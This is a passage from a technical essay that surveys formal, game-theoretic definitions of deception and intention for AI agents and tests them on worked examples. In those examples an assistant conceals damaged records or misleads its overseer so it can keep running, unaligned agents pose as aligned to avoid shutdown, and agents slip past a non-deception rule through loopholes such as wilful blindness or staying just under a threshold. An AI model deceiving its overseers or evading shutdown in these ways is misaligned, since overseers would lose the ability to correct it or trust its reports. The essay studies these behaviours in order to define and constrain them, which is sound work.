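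The theorem can fail with more players because a truthful policy has to inform the target whichever best responses the other players choose, while the incentive to deceive depends only on what they do at the equilibrium in question. An agent's policy might inform the target at that equilibrium but not be truthful, because it would fail to inform her under other best responses.

A further theorem covers two-player games in which the agent affects the target's payoff only by affecting her decision. In these games, the target gets her highest payoff when the agent is truthful and she best-responds. The shutdown game meets this condition, and the overseer gets 1 with a truthful agent instead of 0. The condition fails if she also gets 3 whenever the agent helps. When both types help, she gets 3 on average. A truthful agent that helps only if aligned gives her 1 for the correct shutdowns and 1.5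 for the help, or 2.5 in total. She does better when deceived because the unaligned agent helps her as part of the deception.

The theorem also requires that the fact in question be all the agent could usefully reveal, an assumption the paper doesn't state. Suppose the database assistant has room in its report for only one fact, either whether an index needs rebuilding, which is worth 1 to the overseer if she acts correctly, or whether the records are damaged, which is worth 10. Each problem occurs half the time. If the report covers the index, she gets 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and if it covers the damage, she gets 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. She therefore prefers the second policy, even though only the first is truthful about the index.

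### Ignorance without a false belief

Like the firm in the job market example, the overseer in the shutdown game knows the policies and has no false belief, so on the traditional definition the agent hasn't deceived her.

Biologists and philosophers have the same difficulty with mimicry. The essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes a firefly entering a new area, where it will find a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. Mates flash a signal, and predators imitate it. Once the fireflies have adapted, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A firefly that sees a predator's flash therefore becomes *more* confident, correctly, that a predator is there, but may still fly over and be eaten. Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, conclude that this isn't deception, and that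 not every failure to reveal the whole truth is. Their *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead.

The test that Ward and colleagues use doesn't depend on what a signal means. Under this test, the predator's flash is deceptive because a firefly that could see the predator would stay away. The test also handles a case that is difficult for definitions based on probability.

 

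In a case described by a commenter on the essay, someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west, and asks a witness. Two witnesses in three tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so in one sense the seeker is better informed. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker goes south. A test based on decisions detects the difference, because someone who had seen the object would have gone north.

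Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, reaches similar conclusions by comparing messages. He defines a message as deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Silence can therefore be deceptive too, if the sender could have said something more informative.

Under either definition, an agent breaks the rule by failing to inform. Ward and colleagues say this sets a high standard for truthfulness, which may suit safety-critical uses. Their definition imposes the narrower duty, because it covers only facts that would change the overseer's decision.

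The definition also misses some cases in which an assistant hides two facts at once. Suppose that damaged records or a leaked password would each make the overseer stop the assistant, and that both are rare enough that she lets it continue if she hears of neither. The assistant hides both. If she could see the damage, the assistant would still influence her by hiding the leak, so under the definition it has no incentive to signal the damage. The same reasoning applies to the leak, so it has no incentive to deceive her about either. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they can't disentangle influence that serves two purposes. A designer could close this gap by treating the two facts as one variable.

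### Overseers who do not best-respond

The original database example shows that the assistant's incentive to deceive depends on the overseer's rationality. Without information, letting the assistant go on is worth −4 on average. The assistant wants to go on whatever the state of the records, so if any report persuaded the overseer, it would send that report every morning. An overseer who best-responds therefore ignores the reports and always switches it off. Every policy then gives the assistant the same payoff, so it has no incentive to influence her, and therefore no incentive to deceive her, at any equilibrium.

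Eilat and Neeman (2023) give a reason to accept this. They say one can arguably judge deception only relative to equilibrium expectations, because a receiver who doesn't believe the sender can't be deceived. But the overseer in the original example believed the reports and lost 4 a night. Her trust isn't a best response, so the definition doesn't cover the case that most needs a constraint. Requiring a truthful policy does better here. Always reporting "intact" isn't truthful, since an overseer who saw intact records would let the assistant go on.

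Real overseers do not always best-respond, and deceivers exploit this. For *Inside Deception*, Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026) asked experts in fields from cybersecurity to marketing to examine 21 factors that help to deceive people. Five of the factors mainly conceal the truth, six create false beliefs, and ten seem to trigger reflexive, poorly considered action. An assistant might get approval this way by saying that the approval window closes in two minutes, but an overseer who best-responds would not be hurried. *AI Deception* also criticizes game-theoretic accounts for assuming full rationality and for overlooking deception that arises from accidents of training.

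The players may also disagree about which game they are in. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a human who tests whether an AI agent reports its capabilities honestly, though she can already see them. The agent wrongly believes that she can't see them and that she wants to deploy only weak systems, so it pretends to be weak. It has an incentive to deceive her only in the game it believes it is playing, because in the real game she sees its capabilities. A designer who wants to catch failed attempts at deception therefore has to apply the definition to the agent's model of the game. The paper replaces Nash equilibrium with a procedure that starts at the deepest level of what each player thinks the others think and works upward, assigning best responses.

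### Several equilibria, several verdicts

Suppose damage occurs on only one night in ten. When she has no report, the overseer now does best to let the assistant continue, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. The assistant says "intact" every morning, and she always lets it continue. Whether it has an incentive to deceive depends on what she would do if it said "damaged". If she would stop it, honest reporting earns the assistant less, and all the conditions for deception hold. If she would ignore the report, every policy earns the assistant the same, and the influence condition fails. Both are equilibria, and an auditor who watched every morning couldn't tell them apart. Sobel's definition also depends on her response, because a receiver who ignores all messages can't be deceived by any of them.

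Ward and colleagues planned to narrow the choice of equilibrium with stricter concepts, such as subgame perfect and perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which exclude some unreasonable responses to events that never happen. The nuclear example needs a stricter concept. Ward and colleagues say that below 0.5 the agent has an incentive to deceive at every equilibrium, but in one equilibrium the human would refuse to launch even after reading of an attack. The agent then loses nothing by passing the report on, so it has no incentive to influence her. A stricter concept excludes that equilibrium because her refusal would be irrational. It excludes neither of the database equilibria, since an overseer who heard "damaged" for the first time could reasonably treat it as informative or ignore it.

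At exactly 0.5, the nuclear example has equilibria of both kinds even with sensible responses. Without the report, the human is indifferent between launching and not launching. The agent passes the report on if she would otherwise launch more than half the time, and withholds it if she would launch less than half the time.

Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive at *any* rational outcome of a game. A cautious designer could reject any design that gives the agent an incentive to deceive at one or more of these outcomes. This would catch the case with damage on one night in ten, but not the original case, where no equilibrium gives the assistant the incentive.

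### Truthfulness, honesty and an agent's own beliefs

This definition counts honest mistakes against an agent. Suppose the assistant shares the overseer's payoff, damage again occurs on one night in five, and the checking tool is wrong one night in ten. The assistant reports what the tool shows, and the overseer does best to follow the reports. On 10% of nights she acts differently than she would have if she had seen the records. The assistant could change her decisions by reporting badly, and would have no influence if she saw the damage herself, so it has an "incentive to deceive" her even though it is trying to report accurately. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, similarly objects that definitions that leave out intention, particularly the philosopher Brian Skyrms's, count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

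A designer can avoid this by applying the test to what the tool showed instead of to the damage. An overseer who saw the tool's reading would act just as she does after the report. Ward and colleagues describe the same choice as one between truthfulness and honesty, the distinction that the mistaken referee illustrated earlier. They based their definition on truthfulness. One based on honesty would leave out the nuclear example, because an agent's beliefs in their models are its observations, and the agent in that example hasn't read the report.

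They warn that honesty gives weaker assurance, because an honest agent could still deceive by manipulating its own beliefs. The database assistant could do this if it chose its own checking tool. If damage occurs on one night in ten, an accurate tool and honest reports would let the assistant continue on 90% of mornings. If it picks a tool that always shows "intact", it can honestly report that reading and continue every morning. The overseer would let it continue even if she knew about the tool, because that is still worth 3 to her, but she would get 9 with the accurate tool.

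A test of the reported reading finds no problem, but a test of the damage finds one if she would stop the assistant on a reading of "damaged". In that case, she would have acted differently on the bad mornings had she seen the records. Choosing the tool works like withholding the unread report.

A designer who prefers honesty because it tolerates mistakes could treat the assistant as two players, one that chooses the tool and one that writes the report. Sobel suggests something like this for self-deception, where the receiver is a later version of the sender, perhaps with different preferences. If the player that writes the report aims to be accurate, it would have written "damaged" had it seen the damage, so the player that chose the tool has deceived it.

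## How to test whether an agent intended an outcome

The SmartVault agent misleads the human but gains nothing from her mistakes. A designer needs a test of intention to separate such cases from deliberate deception, and the test shouldn't require deciding whether machines have minds. Ward and colleagues propose one in their 2024 paper on intention. Under their test, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to lead to the outcome.

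For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were certain to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended the payment. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire for the money, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

The test also covers the steps an agent takes toward a goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop others from switching it off before it finishes. The robot could skip any of these steps if it were certain to happen without the robot's effort, so the robot intends all of them. This matters for deception because an agent that misleads its overseer usually does so as a means to something else.

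An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. For example, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. The surgeon didn't intend the death, because letting the patient die without surgery would have been worse than operating with some chance of success.

### Several reasons and particular settings

This first version fails when an agent has several overlapping reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were certain to get the deduction anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. Under the first version, she therefore didn't intend the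 deduction or, by the same reasoning, either of the other two benefits, even though these three benefits are her only reasons for donating.

The second version guarantees a set of outcomes together, and requires that every outcome in the set be needed to make the alternative at least as good. Any two of Alice's three benefits are worth 8, enough to make keeping the money at least as good as donating. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intended all three. She didn't intend the newsletter, because removing it from a set makes no difference.

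The third version adds settings. A setting fixes the value of every chance factor in the model. Suppose a spy in an enemy navy sends signals meant to lead a submarine into a minefield. In some settings the signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then sails into the mines, the spy wanted this outcome but didn't cause it. The test therefore also involves finding a smallest set of settings in which the outcome has to be guaranteed. This set excludes settings where the signal is lost, because the submarine would have taken the same course whatever the spy did.

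### Guaranteeing an outcome in only some settings

An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's rule in every setting. A *contextual intervention* replaces it only in a chosen set of settings, W. In those settings the variable takes the value it would have had under the agent's actual policy π, and elsewhere it follows its usual rule. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

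E[payoff under π] ≤ E[payoff under π̂, with the chosen outcomes fixed in the settings W]

and the inequality fails if anyone removes an outcome or a setting from the chosen ones.

In the database example, the assistant reports "intact" every morning and the overseer believes it. This policy earns the assistant an average of 1 a morning, while honest reporting earns 0.8 because she stops it when the records are damaged. If her response were fixed at "go on" on those mornings, honest reporting would also earn 1. The assistant therefore intends her to let it go on when the records are damaged. It doesn't intend this on the other mornings, because she would also let it go on after an honest report.

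The result changes if the alternative is to stay silent, because she always stops the assistant when it is silent. Her response then has to be fixed on every morning, so the assistant intends all of her approvals, including the deserved ones.

A definition of deception can apply the same calculation to the overseer's false belief. Her response is a fixed rule in the model and need not be a best response, so this definition covers the trusting overseer, whom the incentive-based definition left out.

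### The definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner

The smallest sufficient set and the reference set of alternatives both come from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018). *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* first defines which variables an agent intends to *affect*, much as in the second version above. Under its next definition, an agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of such a variable if that value is possible given the agent's action and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

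Ward and colleagues find two faults in this requirement that the outcome be the best one. In their example, a recommender system earns a reward when a user watches, and it can achieve this by showing either content the user likes or addictive content. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the system. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends the user to fall asleep, although it has no influence over this. It also doesn't intend the user to watch while awake, although that is why it chose the content. The 2024 definition avoids both results. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in the agent's own model, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome.

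Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conceded that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when the result depends on chance, as when someone buys a lottery ticket hoping to win five million dollars. A non-deception constraint shouldn't exempt unlikely outcomes, because a lie that rarely works would escape it. The law doesn't exempt them either. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) cites the case of an assassin who shoots from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits his target, the law counts the hit as intended. The 2024 definition also covers such cases, since it requires only that an intended outcome have some chance of occurring.

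The choice of reference set can hide a motive. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he counts as intending only to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he counts as intending to spare his shoes as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the set may need to include what society regards as the moral choice, which for the database assistant would be an honest report.

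Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job. Studying has a utility of −1, and the grades and the job have a utility of 10 each. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone are sufficient, and the student doesn't count as intending to get the job. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that comes with good grades changes the result to the intuitive one, that the student does intend to get the job. The 2024 definition keeps the rule about smallest sets, so it has the same problem.

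A modeler could create a similar gap for deception. If the graph shows the overseer's approval as a result of her false belief, an agent that wants approval intends the belief. If it shows the approval and the belief as separate effects of the report, the belief is an unintended side effect.

### What the graph can rule out

The graph alone can rule out some intentions but can't confirm any. An agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its payoff, so the graph must contain a chain of arrows from the decision through the outcome to the payoff. Ward and colleagues prove this, and also prove that every graph with such a chain allows some probabilities and payoffs under which the agent does intend the outcome.

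No such chain runs through Alice's car to Bob's payoff, or through the human's guess in SmartVault. The condition is the same as for an incentive to control a variable, so giving an assistant the same reward whatever the overseer decides removes both the incentive and the intention.

This works only if the graph matches the agent's own model and goals. If training has taught the assistant to pursue approval for its own sake, the designer's graph omits the chain that exists in the agent's graph.

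### From the agent's model to its behavior

The version described so far is subjective because it uses the probabilities and payoffs in the agent's own model. In a case from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him this way, because in his own model the pedestrian was someone else. Likewise, an assistant that misreads the disk by honest mistake doesn't intend to give the overseer a false belief, because it thinks the belief is true.

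Some agents may not have a model to inspect. Model-free reinforcement learning teaches an agent which actions lead to reward, but not to predict what those actions will cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition of intention, which requires an agent to want an outcome, believe that its action might cause it, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't require planning, but the paper concedes that attributing even this belief to a model-free agent may be hard to justify.

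Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral version. An observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If the agent does, and the set of fixed outcomes and settings is as small as possible, the agent behaviorally intends the outcome. The observer needs a causal model of the environment but doesn't need to know the agent's beliefs or utilities.

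The two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it earns as much as possible under every intervention, and it must keep its policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition matters because guaranteeing an outcome often produces a tie. If the overseer is certain to let the database assistant continue, always reporting "intact" and reporting honestly both earn 1. An assistant that keeps saying "intact" out of habit would then not count as intending her approval under the behavioral test, but it would under the subjective one.

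The behavioral version can also be too permissive. By this test, a thermostat intended to warm the room, because it stops heating once the room is certain to stay warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

### A game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioral test to reinforcement learning by reinterpreting results published in 2022 by di Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues. In the video game CoinRun, a player has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. One agent, trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and continued to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent hadn't intended to get the coin, or at least that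 the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its policy. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was, so they had intended to get it.

Moving the coin only approximates the test, because it makes the coin easy to collect but doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it whatever it does. A stricter experiment would credit the agent with the coin at the start and check whether it still went looking for it. Ward and colleagues say that checking every smallest set of outcomes is impractical. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that their own version of the problem is intractable in general, though it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

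For language models, Ward and colleagues treat a sentence added to the prompt as the intervention. They tried this on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

| Task | First response | Addition to the prompt | New response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User fears a heart attack and asks about aspirin | Get emergency help, don't self-treat | An ambulance is on its way | Recommends aspirin |
| Get the user to say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | User suggests a banana | Agrees and stops hinting |
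| Get the user to say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | User suggests an apple | Keeps hinting |
| Translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | Translates them | User already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses |

According to the behavioral test, GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help and to say "banana". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user toward saying "monkey", as the account of instrumental goals predicts.

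The C-4 result is harder to accept, because taken literally it means that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user added the sentence naming C-4. Or it may have understood from the start, and the sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, in which case the intention may have been real.

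Another prompt could test this by having the user name C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refuses, the word caused the refusal rather than the guarantee. The same doubt applies to the heart attack example, because telling a model that an ambulance is coming also tells it that the user has already followed the most urgent advice. These demonstrations are single exchanges, so they show how the test would work but not how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

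### Tests of language-model agents since 2025

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a more careful way of editing prompts. In its main example, a model correctly traces a random-number function step by step, then misstates the function's range about 87% of the time. Each proposed cause of the error must be supported by a prompt edit that measurably changes this rate. The paper also lists the proposed causes that failed because the matching edit had no effect. Using this method on the C-4 case would require many responses to each version of the prompt.

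The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a changed response. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, note that a language agent's actions are often only implicit in its text, so comparing words can be misleading. They compare high-level features of the actions instead. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests whether an agent's action changes with the fact that should decide it and stays the same when irrelevant cues change. An agent that reacts to every edit would fail this test, although the behavioral definition might attribute many intentions to it. The paper makes no claim about the agent's psychological states.

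Some measures of "intention" test for something weaker than intending an outcome. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives a model pairs of questions about chains of links, one with the chain intact and one with it broken, and scores any systematic bias in the answers. It counts a bias toward completing chains as an intention to deceive by fabrication, and a bias toward breaking them as an intention to deceive by concealment. This detects a consistent tendency, but it doesn't show that the model gives those answers in order to bring about any outcome. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which rates whether a system can, for example, keep a goal when someone tries to redirect it. This measures a system's capacity for intention, but doesn't show whether the system intended to cause a particular false belief.

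A test may also detect the intention of whoever instructed the agent rather than the agent's own. GPT-4 pursued "banana" because it was instructed to. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when a human specifies the deceptive structure, deceptive output isn't evidence of a deceptive mechanism inside the system. This may not matter much for a constraint, because an assistant that deceives its overseer on a user's instructions still intends the false belief by the 2024 test, and the designer would want to stop it.

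Other researchers look inside the model for the beliefs that the subjective version requires. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent moving through a grid toward a goal. Its internal activity encoded a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its actions were broadly consistent with this map. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that agents' internal states differ well before the decisive act depending on whether they go on to deceive or act honestly, and that altering these states shifts agents toward honesty. Such a signal could give an overseer early warning, but it doesn't identify the agent's reason for lying, so it can't replace either version of the test.

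Robust optimality is the weakest assumption when the test is applied to language models. Ward and colleagues call GPT-4 "arguably" an approximate case because it adapts to many tasks, but they say it is unclear how far the assumption holds for language models. A model might fail to adapt because it lacks the ability or because it isn't pursuing the outcome. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by estimating a model's abilities on subtasks and then measuring how fully it uses them on the whole task. An auditor could run such a check before treating unchanged behavior as evidence that the agent did not intend the outcome.

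### One decision for a whole policy

The 2024 definition allows only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy that covers every step of a task. For example, the database assistant could choose once between always reporting honestly and reporting honestly unless it finds damage.

This representation leaves out when the intention arose. One assistant may plan from the start to conceal any damage, while another plans to be honest and decides to conceal damage only after finding some. If they act alike in every setting, they have the same policy and therefore, under this representation, the same intentions. The difference would matter for a monitor that could interrupt the task. Judging a whole policy also makes it unclear when the agent breaks the rule. Ashton observes that if an AI system counts as intending a crime as soon as it is committed to carrying it out in some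 future circumstance, it could be guilty on deployment, even if that circumstance never arises. This helps designers because it justifies rejecting a policy before the agent has deceived anyone.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes a method that computes two scores from a recorded sequence of steps. One measures the agent's "agency", and the other, the "intention quotient", measures the evidence that the agent acted intentionally. If the agency score is too low or the quotient falls in a middle range, the method generates variations on the recorded events and averages the scores over them. The result can still be "insufficient evidence", which isn't a possible result under the 2024 definition.

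### Foreseen effects and indirect intent

A more serious problem for a constraint is that an agent indifferent to the overseer's beliefs doesn't intend to deceive her, even if it knows that it will. Suppose the database assistant earns 1 for a one-line report and 0.5 for a full one, whatever the overseer does next. One morning, when a table is damaged, it truthfully writes that all automatic checks passed but omits that the checks skip that table. It knows she will almost certainly conclude that the records are intact. If she were certain to believe this even after a full report, the full report would still earn only 0.5, so the assistant would still write the one-line report. It therefore didn't intend her false belief, and a constraint that prohibits only intended false beliefs would allow the report.

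Criminal law has dealt with the same gap. In an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to this case. The payment is worth 100 to the man, a day's shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have a negative value, say −20. Planting the bomb is therefore worth 80. If the payment were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 101 and he would shop instead, so he intends the payment. If the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth −19 and he would still plant the bomb, so he doesn't intend the deaths.

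In law, wanted results are *directly* intended, and foreseen side effects can count as *indirectly* (or obliquely) intended. In Ashton's formal version, an agent that intends one result also indirectly intends a second if it estimates that the second's probability is above a threshold close to 1. The agent can estimate this probability given the action alone or given that the intended result occurs. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely given the action but certain given an insurance payment, so the man still indirectly intends them.

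The calculation of indirect intent doesn't use the agent's payoffs. The first form of the test requires showing that the agent had some aim, but not identifying that aim. Ashton therefore suggests that an algorithm could use the test to restrict its own planning. With a threshold of 95%, this restriction would rule out the one-line report if the assistant puts the chance of misleading the overseer at 97%. Honest mistakes would still be allowed, because the agent doesn't foresee the false belief.

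The designer has to calculate this probability after the agent has observed the damage. Averaged over all mornings, the assistant's policy of writing one-line reports misleads the overseer less than 20% of the time, because damage occurs on only one night in five. A rule based on this average would therefore fail to flag the policy. Even the stricter calculation fails to flag SmartVault if the human guesses at random, because she is then wrong only half the time.

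Indirect intent also includes conduct that people want to allow. A surgeon foresees the harm an operation will do, and an agent can foresee that almost any summary of a long job will leave some small false impression. The law excuses the surgeon through separate doctrines, such as necessity. Another exception covers a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing the fall will injure the child, because his purpose is to prevent harm. A designer would need similar exceptions, and the agent could argue about whether each one applies.

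Another approach attributes the intention to the system's developer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reads the EU's AI Act as treating reasonably foreseeable outcomes as intended by the developer. This standard may help a court, but an agent choosing its next message needs a rule about its own conduct.

An agent could also stay just below the threshold by choosing a message with a 94% chance of misleading the overseer. The law covers such conduct under the lower standard of recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Ashton suggests that an algorithm could escape by misjudging how likely a result is, but expects this to be easier to detect than in a person because an investigator can inspect the algorithm's estimates. This is true of a planner with explicit probabilities, but a language model's estimates are much harder to find.

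An agent can also escape the test by avoiding the evidence. For example, the database assistant might pick a checking tool that always shows "intact". It then foresees no particular false belief, so its report involves neither direct nor indirect intent. Courts have sometimes treated such wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A constraint could do the same by judging the agent on what the accurate tool would have shown.

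## Definition by an intentionally caused false belief, and two ways to enforce it

The test of intention identifies the outcomes an agent acts to bring about, but it doesn't show whether the agent misled anyone. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli combined it with a test of belief in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Under their definition, an agent deceives a target about a claim if three conditions hold:

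- the agent intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes the claim, and the claim is false;
- the agent does not believe the claim.

Sahbane and colleagues restate this definition, turn it into an algorithm and use the algorithm to train agents in two small games. As in Carson's variant of the philosophical definition, the agent doesn't have to believe the claim is false, so Michael can deceive Gertrude about the bridge.

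### Belief read off conduct

The definition identifies belief from behavior, so applying it doesn't require examining the internal workings of the agent or the target. Someone *believes* a claim if she acts as she would had she seen that it is true, and would act differently had she seen that it is false.

If damage occurs on one night in ten, the overseer lets the assistant continue when she gets no report. On a morning when the records are damaged, she acts as she would have if she had seen intact records, but she would have stopped the assistant if she had seen the damage. By this test, she falsely believes the records are intact, even though she correctly puts the probability of damage at 10%.

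Someone can therefore have a false belief under the behavioral test but not under a definition based on probabilities. For example, the overseer in the shutdown game knows the agents' policies. Under the behavioral test, she falsely believes that each unaligned agent is aligned, because she would have shut it down if she had seen its type.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* calls this acceptance, perhaps a better word, because conduct depends on the stakes as well as on probabilities. With the usual payoffs, the overseer lets the assistant go on if she is at least 86% sure that the records are intact. If damaged records cost the company 1 instead of 60, she would let it go on even if she thought they were 90% likely to be damaged. She would still count as believing them intact, although she would only be taking a good bet.

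Sometimes conduct reveals no belief. The basement makes no difference to what Luca does, so he has no behavioral belief about it, and Sam's lie about it isn't deception. Compromise actions are a bigger problem for this test. Suppose the overseer can also order a quick inspection, and does so whenever she is in doubt. She would skip it if she had seen intact records, and stop the assistant if she had seen damage. Ordering the inspection matches neither response, so she counts as believing neither that the records are intact nor that they are damaged. If the assistant slants its report to get a quick inspection that misses the damage, it hasn't deceived her by this test.

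### The war game

The main example in the paper by Sahbane and colleagues is a game between an agent and a target. The agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it knows which it is. It either defends its position or retreats. The target sees this choice and then decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak agent or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 2 if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 for taking its preferred action, which is to defend if it is strong and retreat if it is weak.

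In the equilibrium the paper studies, the agent always defends and the target attacks only if the agent retreats. A weak agent gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. The target cannot do better by attacking a defending agent, because nine in ten of them are strong. The table gives average payoffs against this target, except in the last column, where the target never attacks.

| Agent's policy | Agent gets | Target gets | Agent gets if the target never attacks |
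| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always defend | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| always retreat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Always defending earns the agent 0.1 more than honesty. If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would earn 3.0 and the agent would prefer it, so the agent intends the target not to attack.

When the agent is weak, the target falsely believes that it is strong. The target leaves the agent alone, as it would a strong one, but would have attacked if it had seen that the agent was weak. The agent doesn't believe that it is strong, because its behavior doesn't depend on whether it is strong, and it defends either way. All three conditions hold, so a weak agent deceives the target.

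The paper names the wrong claim in this last step, where it states that the agent does not believe that it is *weak*. An agent that always defends does not believe this either, but the third condition is about the claim that the target falsely believes.

The third condition matters only when the agent can be wrong about the relevant fact. An agent that observes the fact directly always meets the condition, because under the behavioral test it can't hold a false belief about that fact.

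### Honest mistakes, true statements and silence

Suppose the database assistant wants approval but reports whatever its checking tool shows. The tool misreads a damaged disk, the assistant reports "intact", and the overseer falsely believes it. The assistant also believes the records are intact, because it acts as it would if it had seen that they were, and it would have reported damage if it had seen any. The third condition fails, so the mistake isn't deception, even if the assistant gained from it.

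By the same reasoning, the definition does not count overconfidence as deception. Suppose the tool shows a 70% chance of damage, but the assistant reports "intact" because it reports damage only when it is certain. By the behavioral test, the assistant believes that the records are intact, so its report is not deceptive. A designer can fix this by applying the definition to a claim about the tool's reading, which the assistant does see.

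The conditions don't require the agent to say anything false, so true statements can also be deceptive. An assistant that wants approval deceives the overseer with its true report about the automatic checks just as it would with a lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes a game character that researchers built to steer players away from their goals. In tests on simulated players, 95.8% of its successful deceptions relied on misdirection rather than fabrication, mostly through true statements and selective framing, so a rule against false statements would have missed nearly all of them.

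Whether silence counts as deception depends on the reference policy. If damage occurs on one night in ten, the overseer lets a silent assistant go on. An assistant that sees the damage but never reports it therefore earns 1 a morning. Honest reporting would earn 0.9, or 1 if she were certain to let the assistant go on. With honest reporting as the reference policy, the silent assistant therefore intends her approval and deceives her on mornings after damage. If the reference policy is always to report "intact", which also earns 1, the assistant gains nothing by being silent and so intends nothing.

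A poorly chosen reference can let a lie pass in the same way. If the reference is silence, always reporting "intact" earns no more than silence does. The assistant would have got the overseer's approval anyway, so it doesn't count as intending that approval, even though the lie confirms her false belief. If damage instead occurs on one night in five, the overseer stops a silent assistant, so the same comparison detects the lie.

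The definition improves on the conditions in *AI Deception* when the overseer ignores an honest warning. If she lets the assistant continue no matter what it reports, the assistant gains nothing by choosing one report over another and doesn't intend to cause her decision.

A harder case arises when the overseer's mistake seems to be her own. Suppose she assumes the records are intact and lets the assistant continue only if it reports a finished backup, on a form with no room for anything else. One night the records are damaged, and the assistant truthfully reports a finished backup so that it can continue. It intends her approval, relative to the alternative of submitting no form. She acts as if the records were intact, and the assistant doesn't share this belief, so all three conditions hold.

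By the behavioral test, she had no belief about the records until she read the form, because without a finished backup she would have stopped the assistant whatever state the records were in. An agent that causes a decision can therefore cause a behavioral belief about facts it never mentioned. This result looks unfair to the assistant, because she had already assumed the records were intact.

### A version without intention

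*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (April 2026) uses the three conditions to decide which research its proposed system of safeguards covers. However, its one-sentence definition of a "deceptive algorithm" leaves out intention. Under this definition, an algorithm is deceptive if it causes a target to accept a false claim and doesn't operate as though the claim were true.

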